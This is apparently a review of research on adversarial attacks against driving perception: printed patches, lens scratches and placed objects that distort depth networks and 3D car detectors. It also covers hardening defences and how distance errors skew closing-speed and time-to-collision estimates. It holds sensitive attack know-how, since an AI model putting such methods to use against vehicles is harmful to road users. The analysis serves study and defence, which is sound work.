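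The detector did best on route 1, both with and without the patch, and the patch caused the smallest depth error there. Relative to the unpatched car, detections fell by 90% on route 1 and by 97% on each of the other routes. The routes differed in lighting, turns and background, but Cheng and colleagues did not separate the effects of these conditions, so it is unclear why route 1 differed. Routes 2 and 3 had almost equal detection rates under attack, although their mean depth errors differed by more than a metre.

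The 1,278 patched frames come from three drives of about a minute and a half each, with one car and one patch. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the result is less precise than the number of frames suggests. The order of the 66 frames in which the detector found the car also matters for braking, but the published counts don't give it. If the 45 on route 1 were consecutive, they lasted nine seconds, long enough to track the car and estimate its speed. If they came one at a time, a tracker that waits for several detections in a row would never have confirmed the car.

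A person drove the car with no software control, so this test covers the point cloud and the detector but not tracking or braking.

### What the loss rates leave out

Cheng and colleagues classed each case as detected or not detected. They did not report how many boxes the detector returned in the wrong place, or how close a box had to be to the car to count as a detection. If they accepted any box that belonged to the car, the losses are true disappearances. If they required overlap with the car's real position, some of the losses may be boxes several metres too far back, which would still give a planner an obstacle to brake for. Their example image shows no box around the patched car, but it is only one scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* counts lost and shifted cars separately, but only for direct monocular 3D detectors.

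The short range of the detector tests is a bigger limitation. Cheng and colleagues ran the detector only out to 7 m in the pasted scenes and about 10 m on the road. They measured the patched car's depth error out to 35 m, and it was largest close up but always above 3 m. At 35 m, a 3 m error is only 9% of the distance, so a detector would be more likely to misplace the car than to miss it.

Whether a car stops in time for a stationary obstacle depends on what it detects at those untested distances. Cheng and colleagues used an estimate that a car travelling at 55 mph needs about 35 m to brake. At that speed, a car that first detects the obstacle at 7 m will crash even without the patch, while losing the box at 7 m may hardly matter to a car that started braking at 40 m. They suggest that the victim would keep approaching until it collides, but this would require the detector to miss the obstacle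 at longer range too. The road test is more relevant to slow traffic, where cars follow at 7 to 10 m and another car may move into the gap, first becoming an obstacle at close range.

The loss rates are also for an attacker who knows the depth network. In the appendix, a patch made for Monodepth2 caused a mean error of 1.9 m on Depth Hints and 0.3 m on ManyDepth. The 0.3 m error is within the strict IoU limit of 0.7 m, so the detector would probably still find the car, but the 1.9 m error is in the range where the effect on PointPillars is unknown. A patch made for Depth Hints transferred much better, causing a 9.0 m error on Monodepth2. Moving a patch to a different vehicle mattered less, with mean errors of 5.4 to 9.7 m on Monodepth2.

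Cheng and colleagues tested detection only for cars, so the rates don't extend to other road users. The optimised patches also caused mean depth errors of 10 to 14 m on pedestrians and 3.6 to 8.3 m on a traffic barrier, but the study didn't measure how often the detector missed either. It also used only one detector, which has no backup 2D detection in the camera image.

### Newer depth networks

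Monodepth2 and Depth Hints date from 2019 and ManyDepth from 2021. Researchers now more often use general-purpose networks such as Depth Anything, Metric3D and UniDepth, which are trained on much larger and more varied sets of images. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked one of these networks and then run a 3D detector on its point clouds.

Recent work covers parts of that test. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from the scene, as judged by the depth estimates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reports results for both depth estimation and detection, but from separate models, so no wrong depth map reached a detector. One of its three depth networks is again Monodepth2.

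Its depth errors are still useful for judging scale. The scratches made target vehicles seem up to 36% farther away or 32% closer on average. For a car at 7 m, a 36% error is 2.5 m, compared with 6.3 to 16.8 m in the PointPillars test. An error of that size might make a pseudo-LiDAR detector lose the car, misplace it or do neither, and the near-total losses that Cheng and colleagues found can't be used to predict which.

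Ajadalu's comparison supplies the other half of the missing test. It uses Depth Anything V2 with a detector retrained on its clouds, but includes no attack. Attack studies need such a baseline because the newer networks make large errors even without an attack. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) reports that networks that estimate distance in metres still fail in everyday scenes, mostly by getting the scale wrong. A detector trained on clouds with such errors might handle a moderately enlarged car better than PointPillars did, or it might miss more cars before any attack. Unless an attack study also counts detections of the car without the patch, it would attribute misses caused by the network's own errors to the patch.

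### Does a hardened depth network bring the car back?

The 2022 study tried five ways of cleaning the image before it reached the depth network. JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise and an autoencoder (a network that tries to rebuild the image without the disturbance) all left mean errors above 5 m. Median blur reduced the attack's effect but also made the estimates for the plain car much worse. Cheng and colleagues left retraining the depth network on attacked images as an open problem, because such training normally needs true distances and these networks learn without them.

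Cheng, Han and colleagues solved this by using two views of the same scene. They paste a car into both views at a known distance and alter its pixels in one view to fool the network. They then use the network's depth estimate for the altered view to rebuild the clean view from the other one. A wrong estimate distorts the rebuilt car, and training reduces that distortion.

Depth estimates for attacked cars improved greatly. In attacks that altered a tenth of the car's pixels, the mean error for cars 5 to 30 m away fell from 6.08 m to 0.25 m on Monodepth2, from 3.19 m to 0.27 m on Depth Hints and from 2.68 m to 0.30 m on ManyDepth. Accuracy on ordinary KITTI images barely changed, with Monodepth2's mean error rising from 2.13 m to 2.16 m.

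The 2024 study did not report 3D detection for any hardened network. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), its earlier conference version, lists 14 appendices, none on detection. In the 2024 study's depth maps of a real car carrying the printed patch, the hole in the car's rear disappears with the hardened network. The original and hardened networks processed the same footage, so the patch cannot have been optimised separately for each and was probably made for the original.

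For a car like the one used in training, restoring the depth should restore most detections. An average change of 25 cm is well within the strict IoU limit and would hardly alter the shape of the point cloud. For other objects the case is weaker, as the tests on Monodepth2 show:

| Attacked object | Mean error, original network | Mean error, hardened network | Pixels within 25% of the clean estimate, hardened |
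|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 99% |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 91% |
| White sedan | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 78% |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 89% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 54% |

The detector might still return a box for the white sedan, but KITTI's scoring would reject it because the shift of 1.41 m is just over the looser IoU limit of 1.33 m. The last two rows again show the weakness of using a mean. The grey SUV and the barrier have almost the same mean error, but about four times as many of the barrier's pixels are off by more than 25%.

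Stronger attacks also cause more depth error that hardening does not remove. When the attacker could change every pixel of the car by up to a fifth of the brightness range, the hardened Monodepth2 still had a mean error of 3.46 m, down from 17.10 m before hardening. This attack requires control over the image itself, which a printed patch does not give.

These errors all compare the attacked estimate with the same network's estimate for the unattacked car, so a hardened network that always placed a car 2 m too far away would score perfectly. Zhao and colleagues found their own patch less effective on a hardened network than on the original, but they also noted considerable errors on the unattacked car. They show this in depth maps without giving figures. Those errors are hard to reconcile with the nearly unchanged KITTI average, but the average covers whole images, so errors limited to nearby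 cars might barely change it.

The detector may need retraining as well. PointPillars was trained on point clouds from the original Monodepth2, and a hardened network may place the edges and surfaces of cars differently. A fair test would train a separate detector on each network's point clouds, then count the lost and displaced cars for each, with and without the patch.

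## Are detectors that skip the depth map misled as badly?

In the most direct comparison so far, attacks changed the distances estimated by direct monocular 3D detectors much less than those estimated by depth networks. But when researchers altered images to fool a depth network, the detectors also missed up to half of the target cars.

### How a direct detector estimates distance

The simplest direct detectors regress depth, meaning that one branch of the network is trained to output each object's distance as a single number. The design does not determine which cues the branch uses. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that such detectors rely on how high an object sits in the image, much as van Dijk and de Croon found for a depth network. Mounting the camera higher makes every car appear lower in the image, so a detector that relies on this cue will underestimate their distance.

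They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with GUP Net, a detector trained with the camera at normal car height. Raising the camera by 0.76 m made its distance estimates 0.63 m too short on average, and lowering it by 0.70 m made them 0.53 m too long. Vertical position may not be the whole reason, because a higher camera also shows more of the roof, which makes a car taller in the image and so makes it seem nearer.

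Other detectors use the pinhole relation, with a predicted height H and the height h of the 2D box. To get from the near side of the car to its centre, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues add half of its extent along the line of sight:

z = fH/h + (L/2)|sin γ| + (W/2)|cos γ|

Here L and W are the car's length and width. The angle γ is 0° when the car is side-on to the camera and 90° when it points straight towards or away from the camera. A wrong heading therefore changes the calculated distance by only a limited amount. For a car 4.4 m long and 1.8 m wide, mistaking a rear view for a side view shortens the distance by 1.3 m. Errors in H and h can change the distance more because they scale the whole first term.

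The formula also shows how knowledge of car sizes could limit an attack. Suppose a network trained on ordinary cars only predicts heights between 1.4 and 1.9 m. If the true height is 1.5 m and the 2D box is right, the first term can be at most 7% too short or 27% too long. To double it, an attacker would also have to shrink the 2D box to 63% of its proper height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 7 m away is 214 pixels tall, so its box would have to shrink to 136 pixels. The limit is much weaker for distant cars. At 35 m, a box only four pixels too short adds 10% to the distance.

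Few detectors enforce such limits. According to *SPAN* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), most predict the centre, depth, size and heading in separate branches that need not agree. A detector can therefore return a box of normal size at twice the true distance, even though that box would cover only half of the car's height in the image. *SPAN* adds a projection constraint, which penalises any 3D box whose outline in the image doesn't fit the 2D box. The penalty applies only during training, so it cannot reject a misplaced box when the detector is in use. Some older detectors calculated the car's position from this constraint, but slight errors in the 2D box then caused large changes in the calculated position.

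Averaging several depth estimates is another possible safeguard. *CHARM3R* averages the regressed depth with a distance calculated from the camera's height and the point where the car touches the road. An attack that changed only one of the two would have half its usual effect. But both come from the same image, so an attack may well change both.

Bird's-eye-view detectors convert the image into a top-down grid before they detect cars. For each part of the image, many of them estimate the probability of each of a range of distances, and use these probabilities to place image features in the grid. If this internal depth map is wrong, the features land in the wrong cells, as points do in a pseudo-LiDAR cloud. Other detectors avoid this step by starting from candidate 3D positions and looking up the image features at the pixels where those positions project.

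*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) compared detectors with and without a depth estimate under small pixel changes and under patches pasted onto the objects. Those without one were potentially more robust. Detectors that use depth to move features into the grid needed precise depth estimates, and the grid gave no extra protection against attacks on classification. The detectors also differ in other ways, so this only suggests that the internal depth map is the weak point.

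### Scratches optimised for each model

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* compares depth networks with direct detectors. In its SLASH attack, headlights or sunlight reflected from the target car strike two small scratches on the camera lens or its cover, creating a bright streak across the car in the image. The researchers simulated these streaks in 892 frames from 33 nuScenes scenes. For each target car, they searched for the scratches that made it seem as near or as far as possible throughout a sequence of 3 to 20 frames.

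The table gives the change in relative depth error caused by the scratches. Target loss is the average over both directions of attack.

| Model | Day, nearer | Day, farther | Night, nearer | Night, farther | Target loss, day | Target loss, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (depth) | −20.3% | +14.3% | −29.1% | +8.5% | – | – |
| md4all (depth) | −15.7% | +11.5% | −32.4% | +23.0% | – | – |
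| DCPI-Depth (depth) | −9.3% | +5.0% | −8.8% | +35.9% | – | – |
| FCOS3D (detector) | −2.1% | +3.4% | −1.7% | +6.5% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD (detector) | −2.1% | +2.9% | −1.9% | +6.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| OVM3D (detector) | −4.3% | +3.4% | −7.5% | +8.5% | 6.7% | 0.8% |

The largest shift was 35.9% for a depth network and 8.5% for a detector, or 7.2 m and 1.7 m for a car at 20 m. Even the 1.7 m error exceeds the looser IoU limit of about 1.3 m, so a benchmark would count that box as wrong. The detectors' advantage also varies. At night, the attack made cars appear 8.8% nearer on DCPI-Depth and almost as much nearer, 7.5%, on OVM3D.

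The total error affects the planner, and it includes the error the model makes without an attack. Without an attack, OVM3D placed cars 7.2% too near at night, so the attack meant to make them seem farther away brought its average error close to zero, while the opposite attack left cars almost 15% too near. md4all placed cars 13.9% too far at night, and the "farther" attack raised its average error to about 37%.

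The researchers suggest that detectors are less affected because they treat each object as a whole and learn typical sizes for each category. This explanation fits the limit on H in the pinhole relation, but the researchers did not test it, for example by removing the size information from a detector.

The researchers optimised the scratches separately for each model, so the table compares how far their search could push each one, not how the models respond to the same image. It supports the claim that, at least with this search, an attacker gains less control over distance by tuning scratches for a direct detector than for a depth network.

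The search may have limited the detectors' shifts. It heavily penalised any scratch pattern that made a detector lose the target, which steered it away from the patterns that disturbed detection most. It was also limited to 100 patterns per sequence. Doubling that number raised Monodepth2's largest shift from 29.1% to 33.4%, but the researchers did not try the larger number on the detectors.

The percentages also measure different things for the two kinds of model. A depth network's estimate is the mean depth over all pixels in the car's 2D box, including the streak and any background, whereas a detector's is the distance to the centre of one predicted 3D box. So if a streak changes the estimated depth of background pixels in the 2D box, that counts as an error for the depth network even if the estimates for the car's own pixels are unchanged.

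Random scratches remove the effect of separate optimisation. The average shift they caused was up to 7.8% for the depth networks and no more than 1.3% for the detectors. This also suggests that detectors are less sensitive, although shifts in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged.

### The same scratches on every model

The study's appendix has a better comparison. The researchers applied the scratches optimised for each model unchanged to all six models, using night-time images from the front camera.

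Scratches made for a depth network hardly changed where the detectors placed the cars they still found, with average shifts of 1.4% at most, but the detectors missed between 13% and 52% of the cars. FCOS3D missed the most, 52.4%, with scratches made for DCPI-Depth. These scratches shifted DCPI-Depth's own estimates by 35.6%, but shifted FCOS3D's estimates for the cars it still found by only 0.4% on average.

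The low night-time losses in the first experiment are therefore weak evidence of safety. Detectors lost under 1% of targets when the search penalised those losses, and at least 13% when the search left the detectors out. An attacker who wants a car to go undetected would have no reason to include the penalty.

The scoring may also partly explain the small shifts. The researchers counted a box as the target only if its outline in the image overlapped enough with the target's outline. A normal-sized box placed 36% too far away covers only about 54% of the target's outline, and one at twice the distance covers 25%. Depending on the threshold, the researchers may have counted some badly misplaced cars as missed.

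Scratches optimised against the detectors give the clearest evidence that depth networks are easier to shift. Those made for FCOS3D moved FCOS3D's estimates by 3.8% and DCPI-Depth's by 15.6%. In seven of the nine pairings of a detector's scratches with a depth network, the depth network shifted more than the detector. Separate optimisation cannot explain this result, because optimising the scratches against the detector should have made the detector shift more.

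### A real scratch at fixed viewpoints

The researchers also engraved scratches on acrylic and glass covers. They filmed a stationary white SUV with two cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and varied the angle between the light and the camera's axis. They then ran OVM3D on both recordings and treated the estimate from the clean camera as the true distance.

By day, the scratches made the SUV seem up to 10.7% nearer, and the detector never missed it. At night, with the light at 15 degrees, the SUV seemed 16.9% farther away. That is twice the largest average shift on nuScenes, so errors at particular angles can be considerably larger than the averages. When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, OVM3D missed the SUV in every frame with the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames with the clean one. The researchers attribute these misses to glare that overexposed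 the SUV. With the high beams on, the detector missed the SUV in every frame with either cover.

This test shows that a real scratch can mislead a direct detector. It included only OVM3D, so it doesn't show whether a depth network would do worse. A further test with an approaching car included md4all, but its results mainly concern closing speed.

### Ordinary objects beside the road

Another attack appears to make a direct detector fail almost completely. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed everyday objects such as ladders, bins and clumps of grass where they would most change a depth network's estimate for something else in the scene. In KITTI images with the objects edited in, the median depth error for vehicles was 11.2 m. In 200 real scenes, the average error across all target types, including trees and buildings, was 10.1 m.

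They also ran a direct detector, MonoCon, on scenes with and without the objects:

| IoU threshold | AP without the attack | AP with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.04% | 20.3% |
| 0.6 | 85.63% | 5.33% |
| 0.7 | 72.38% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 61.27% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 55.88% | 0% |

The scores without the attack are far too high for single-camera 3D detection on KITTI. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues report that their detector outperforms MonoCon at the 0.7 threshold. Their detector scored 30.34% for easy cars on the official test images and 35.86% on the validation images, so MonoCon's standard score must be less than half of the 72.38% in the table. Scoring the boxes in bird's-eye view would not explain the difference, because the best validation score in that view is 46.29%.

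The figure for the 0.9 threshold is even less plausible. By the IoU formula for a shifted box, the predicted box for a 4 m car seen from behind passes that threshold only if its distance is right to within 0.21 m, even if its size, heading and sideways position are perfect. An AP of 55.88% would mean that MonoCon was about this accurate for more than half of the cars.

Perhaps Zheng, Hu and colleagues scored 2D boxes in the image, or compared the 3D boxes with something other than KITTI's labels. The scores under attack look more like scores for 3D boxes. In one of their examples, a bin shifts a distant car by about 5 m, which would leave no overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

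If the scores are for 2D boxes, the attack made MonoCon miss cars or outline them badly, and the table has no information about distance. If they are for 3D boxes, the baseline is wrong and the true size of the drop is unknown. In either case, the fall from 91.04% to 20.3% is evidence that the altered scenes seriously disturbed the detector, but it doesn't measure how far the attack shifts a direct detector's estimates, and it doesn't contradict the small shifts under SLASH.

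It is also unclear how much of that disturbance came from the careful placement. A bin or a ladder can hide part of a car, and that alone may make a detector miss it. Placing the same objects at random would have measured this effect. Hiding part of the car cannot be the only cause, since in one example a ladder shifts the detected position of a car that it does not overlap in the image.

The objects that caused the largest depth errors did not harm detection most. Roadblocks had the smallest median depth error of the nine kinds of object, at 4.2 m, yet they reduced MonoCon's AP to 10.25%. Only ladders reduced it further, to 9.56%. Flags had the largest depth error, at 25.8 m, but were not among the three most harmful to detection. This comparison is loose because the depth errors cover all targets, while the AP covers only vehicles. Still, it gives little reason to predict a direct detector's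 performance from a depth network's error.

### Changing the pixels directly

An attacker who can alter the image itself can defeat direct detectors almost completely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvMono3D*, changed the pixels of KITTI images in small steps. The steps alternated between three aims: worsening the detector's 2D boxes, worsening its 3D boxes and worsening its depth estimates. For cars of moderate difficulty, all four detectors lost more than 90% of their AP:

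| Detector | AP, clean images | AP, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 16.44% | 1.04% |
| MonoDLE | 12.26% | 0.86% |
| MonoDDE | 16.31% | 0.74% |
| DID-M3D | 17.11% | 1.37% |

These clean scores are typical for direct detectors on KITTI, unlike the baseline in *π-Jack*. Li and colleagues did not report distance errors or target loss, so we can't tell whether the scores dropped because the detectors missed the cars or misplaced them. At the 0.7 threshold, a 2% distance error is enough to fail a detection of a car at 35 m, so modest shifts could account for much of the drop. The attack also targeted the 2D boxes, which would make detectors miss cars.

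Training on attacked images recovered part of the loss. It raised GUP Net's score under attack from 1.04% to 4.93% but lowered its score on clean images from 16.44% to 13.60%. The detector that Li and colleagues designed for this kind of training did best, scoring 8.00% under attack and 14.91% on clean images.

### Through the depth map or through the image?

If an attack fools a depth network and a 3D detector fails in the same scene, the error may have passed through the depth map to the detector, which is propagation. The altered image may instead have misled the two networks independently, which is a shared image attack.

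For some detectors, we can tell from their inputs whether errors in the depth map caused their failures. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, PointPillars received only points computed from the depth map, so the patch could make it miss cars only by corrupting that map. MonoCon and FCOS3D receive only the image, so a separate network's depth map cannot cause their failures.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues also tested a network that marks which parts of an image are road. The overlap between the marked and true road areas fell from 0.942 to 0.867 under attack, and it fell most for the objects that caused large depth errors. They concluded that the wrong depth had disrupted road segmentation, but the road network works from the image and doesn't use the depth map. The depth network and the road network both did worse because both processed the altered scene.

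In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) measured how far an attack on detection carries over to depth estimation, and vice versa, when the two networks share only the input image. They altered the surface of a 3D car model, rendered it from several viewpoints, and gave the images to three detectors and three depth networks. When they optimised the surface only to prevent detection, the depth networks' average relative error rose by 17.1%. When they optimised it only to change the estimated depth, the detectors' AP fell by 5.6%. Both changes are relative to the values without an attack, so a depth error of 18.8%, the starting point in their main comparison, would rise to 22.0%.

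They concluded that attacks transfer about three times as strongly from detection to depth as from depth to detection. The ratio means little, because a detection score cannot fall by more than 100% while a depth error can grow without limit. The attacks also differed in strength, since the depth attack was designed to shift depth by at most about 10%, while the detection attack pushed the detector's confidence towards zero. A depth attack designed to double the estimated distance might disturb detection far more.

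The 17.1% is also hard to reconcile with the study's main comparison, in which attacking both tasks at once raised the depth error by only 5.9%. *BiTAA* does establish that a shared image attack can work in both directions. However, all three of its detectors output only 2D boxes, so it provides no evidence about misplaced 3D boxes. The best evidence that a shared image attack affects 3D detectors is that scratches designed to fool depth networks made them lose 13 to 52% of targets.

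Many systems use both the image and a depth map, including Frustum PointNet, which first finds cars in the image, and many bird's-eye-view detectors. For these, researchers could separate the two explanations by swapping inputs and running the detector four times on each scene:

| Image | Depth map | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The detector's ordinary errors |
| Clean | Attacked | Damage that travels through the depth map |
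| Attacked | Clean | Damage that the image does directly |
| Attacked | Attacked | The full effect of the attack |

If the attacked depth map does as much damage with a clean image as the full attack does, errors passed from the depth map to the detector are enough to explain the failure. If the attacked image does as much damage with a clean depth map, the attacked image's direct effect on the detector is enough. The detector might also fail only when both inputs are wrong, which would mean that either input, when clean, can normally make up for errors in the other.

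With a bird's-eye-view detector, researchers would record its internal depth estimates for the attacked image and insert them while it processes the clean one. If the attack adds an object to the scene, they should swap the depth only over the target's pixels, because the added object is really there and belongs in the depth map. They would also need a control, because a slight mismatch between the image and the depth map might be enough to make the detector fail. Swapping depth maps between two clean photographs of the same scene would show how often that happens.

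A direct detector that outputs one depth per object allows a simpler swap, in which researchers replace parts of its predicted boxes with the true values. Kumar and colleagues did this for GUP Net after changing the camera's height. The table gives AP at the 0.7 threshold:

| Values replaced with the true ones | Camera 0.70 m lower | Original height | Camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46% | 53.82% | 7.23% |
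| Size | 10.32% | 56.24% | 7.20% |
| Depth | 34.82% | 69.99% | 39.03% |
| Depth and position across the image | 65.44% | 82.36% | 80.70% |
| All | 78.44% | 85.20% | 82.28% |

Depth was the largest single source of error, and correcting the size hardly helped. With all values corrected (last row), the lower camera scored only about 7 percentage points less than the original one, compared with 44 points before correction, so most of the drop came from misplaced boxes. Correcting boxes cannot restore cars that the detector never reported or remove false alarms, so these account for the remaining gap. The same procedure on the images from *AdvMono3D* would show how much of the fall to about 1% came from missed cars.

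No published study appears to have run either swap on attacked images. Doing so would show which part of the system needs a defence. A hardened depth network, such as the one Cheng, Han and colleagues trained, can stop only errors that pass through the depth map. It would not help FCOS3D or MonoCon, or Frustum PointNet if the altered image stopped its 2D detector from finding the car.

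## When does a wrong distance become a wrong closing speed?

If the detector still finds the car ahead but puts it at the wrong distance, the tracking software calculates the closing speed from a series of wrong distances. That speed can be right, too high or too low, depending on how the error changes as the gap shrinks.

Let z be the true gap and v the true closing speed. A dot marks a rate of change, so ż = −v. Suppose the estimated gap is kz, where k is one plus the relative depth error (1.3 means 30% too far). The estimated gap then changes at the rate

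kż + k̇z

and the estimated closing speed is kv − k̇z.

### One distance error, many times to collision

If k is constant, k̇ is zero and the estimated closing speed is kv. Dividing the estimated gap kz by kv gives z/v, the true time to collision. Judging from the optics, the lens attack by Zhou, Yan and colleagues may come close to this case, because a fixed lens should change the size of a car's image by nearly the same factor at every distance. Cruise control would still follow too closely, since it also uses the estimated gap itself.

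If the estimated distance is the true distance plus a constant b, the estimated closing speed is still correct, but the estimated time to collision is off by b/v, where v is the closing speed. An offset of 3 m adds 0.3 s when the gap closes at 10 m/s and 1.5 s when it closes at 2 m/s.

If k changes, the term k̇z is a false speed. It appears even when the true gap is constant. For a lead vehicle that stays 20 m ahead, a k that rises by 0.05 per second makes the vehicle seem to pull away at 1 m/s. Writing T for the true time to collision and T′ for the estimated one, the general result is

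1/T′ = 1/T − k̇/k

The gap seems to stop shrinking when k̇/k equals 1/T. This requires k to grow by only 10% a second when the collision is 10 s away, but by 50% a second when it is 2 s away. A slowly changing error therefore matters most for obstacles that are far away or closing slowly.

Cheng and colleagues' printed patch caused its largest errors, in metres, at close range. When an overestimate of distance grows during the approach, the system also underestimates the closing speed, and both errors make the estimated time to collision too long.

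The same error can also make the distance too large and the time to collision too short. If the distance z is calculated from the point where the car meets the road, a fixed error in the horizon adds a constant to 1/z. When this makes the estimated distance k times the true distance, differentiating gives a closing speed k² times the true speed. The estimated time to collision is therefore T/k, where T is the true time, so a car that seems too far away also seems likely to arrive too soon. Networks such as Monodepth2 output inverse depth, and a constant error in that output would have the same effect.

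*Tool development and quantitative analysis for naturalistic Left Turn Across Path/Opposite direction* (Meng and Wang, 2016) reports this effect without any attack. Meng and Wang filmed an oncoming car from a stationary one and calculated its distance from the contact point. Changing the assumed camera pitch by 0.4 degrees changed the calculated distance by 8 m at 35 m, but by less than 2 m at 20 m. This raised the car's estimated speed from 20.7 to 25.2 km/h, when its actual speed was about 20 km/h.

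The table compares these errors for a car 20 m away that closes at 10 m/s, so the true time to collision is 2 s. In every row the estimated gap is 26 m.

| Error | Estimated closing speed | Estimated time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 1.3 | 13 m/s | 2.0 s |
| Constant offset of 6 m | 10 m/s | 2.6 s |
| Factor at 1.3 and rising by 0.3 a second | 7 m/s | 3.7 s |
| Factor at 1.3 and falling by 0.3 a second | 19 m/s | 1.4 s |
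| Constant error in 1/z | 16.9 m/s | 1.5 s |

A study that reports only "6 m too far at 20 m" could mean any of these.

### When the speed comes from another source

The errors in the first row cancel only because the software calculates both the gap and the speed from the same wrong distances. For a stationary obstacle, the closing speed is the car's own speed, which its wheel sensors measure. If the software used that measurement, it would divide 26 m by the correct 10 m/s and get 2.6 s. The more reliable speed makes the time to collision less accurate because it no longer has an error that cancels the one in the gap.

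The software also has to identify the obstacle as stationary. If it compares the camera's closing speed of 13 m/s with the car's speed of 10 m/s, it will calculate that the obstacle is itself moving towards the car at 3 m/s. With k = 0.7, the same obstacle would appear to be moving at 3 m/s in the same direction as the car.

Seyffarth points out in *Design and Analysis of an Image-based ACC Controller* that radar measures speed directly and a camera cannot. Camera software has to estimate speed by comparing images over time. Openpilot's network does this internally, and nothing forces the errors in its distance and speed outputs to match. If the estimated distance is 1.3 times the true value and the estimated closing speed is 0.8 times, the computed time to collision is about 1.6 times what it should be.

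Zhou, Chen and colleagues argue that an attack on cruise control has to influence both the estimated distance and the estimated closing speed. They cite an earlier attack on a production system that did so with a large patch on the back of a truck. Their own attack recomputes its changes to the image while the car drives, accounting for how consecutive frames depend on each other.

### Time to collision without a distance

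Software can also skip the distance. A car of real width W has an image width of w = fW/z pixels. As the gap shrinks the image grows, and its relative rate of growth is

ẇ/w = v/z

which is one divided by the time to collision. The focal length and the real width cancel out.

With two images taken Δt apart, the time to collision at the second image is Δt/(S − 1), where S is the obstacle's width in the second image divided by its width in the first. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide is 90 pixels wide at 20 m. Half a second later, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 15 m away and 120 pixels wide. S is 1.33, so the formula gives 1.5 s, which matches 15 m divided by 10 m/s. The collision warning of Dagan and colleagues relies on this kind of measurement.

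Neither a wrong depth map nor a wrong guess at the vehicle's size affects this calculation. A lens that shrinks every image of the car by the same factor also leaves S unchanged. A box that is 9 pixels too wide in both images raises the result from 1.5 s to 1.65 s. The harmful errors change the measured width from one image to the next. If an attack gradually narrows the box so that the second width is 108 pixels instead of 120, the result is 2.5 s. An altered image that makes the detector draw a bad box could do this, even though the calculation uses no depth map.

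Seyffarth, at BMW, designed a cruise control that uses image width and its growth instead of distance and speed. It accelerates or brakes until the lead vehicle reaches a target width in the image. To find that target for a vehicle of unknown size, it multiplies the measured image width by an estimated distance. The product should be constant for any one vehicle, so the controller can smooth it heavily without reacting more slowly to changes in the gap.

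These equations imply that if the distance were always 30% too long, the target width would be 30% too large, and a car aiming for a 30 m gap would settle at 23 m. An ordinary controller would make the same mistake. If the distance were wrong for only a few frames, smoothing would remove most of the error, and the measured width and its growth would remain correct. Seyffarth likewise distinguishes noise, which this controller is built to resist, from a constant offset, which it cannot correct.

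*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance camera maker Mobileye, uses the same idea. Because a vehicle's real width does not change, the method averages the estimated width over many frames, then calculates the distance in each frame from this smoothed width and the current image width. An error in the smoothed width multiplies every distance by nearly the same factor k, rather than one that varies from frame to frame, and a constant k does not affect the time to collision.

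### Why the software has to smooth

A closing speed calculated from two successive frames is too noisy to use, even when the distance estimates are good. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error of 0.5 m (one standard deviation) and the camera takes 20 frames a second. The difference between two estimates then has an error of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 m. Dividing by the 0.05 s between frames gives a speed error of 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h.

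Using two frames a full second apart reduces the error to 0.7 m/s. Fitting a straight line through all 21 estimates in that second reduces it to about 0.36 m/s.

Image width has the same problem. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the image of the car in the example grows by 2.3 pixels per frame. At 60 m it grows by a quarter of a pixel. Meng and Wang, building on the accuracy analysis by Stein, Mano and Shashua, give the speed error as roughly

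z²A/(fWΔt)

where A is the error, in pixels, in the measured change of width. The error grows with the square of the distance, whatever the closing speed. In their worst case the vehicle was 35 m away, the frames were 0.25 s apart and A was 2.2 pixels. The speed error was 10.55 m/s.

A longer interval reduces this error but introduces another, because the speed may change during it. If the closing speed changes steadily at a rate a, its average over the interval differs from its final value by aΔt/2. Meng and Wang derived the interval that minimizes the worst-case total error. For their camera, a vehicle 1.9 m wide at 35 m, a one-pixel error and a closing speed that changes by 2 m/s per second, their formula gives an interval of about 1.1 s. The worst-case total is still more than 2 m/s. They marked the vehicles by hand in low-resolution video, so an automatic system with a sharper camera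 should do better.

### What a Kalman filter does with a false distance

Most tracking software uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the gap and the closing speed. It repeats three steps for every frame:

1. It predicts the new gap by subtracting the distance that the estimated closing speed would cover in one frame.
2. It compares the measured gap with the prediction.
3. It corrects the gap by a fraction of the difference, and corrects the closing speed too. If the measured gap is longer than predicted, it lowers the closing speed.

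The sizes of the corrections are called gains. The filter sets them based on assumptions about how noisy the measurements are and how much the motion can change between frames. A filter tuned for noisy measurements and steady motion has low gains and smooths heavily.

The figures below are calculated for an example filter, not measured on an attacked car. The filter runs at 20 frames a second, and its gains have settled. In each frame, it corrects its estimate of the gap by 20% of the difference between the measured and predicted gap, and its estimate of the closing speed by 0.45 m/s for every metre of that difference. These gains are right for measurement errors of 0.5 m and a closing speed that changes randomly by about 1.1 m/s in a second.

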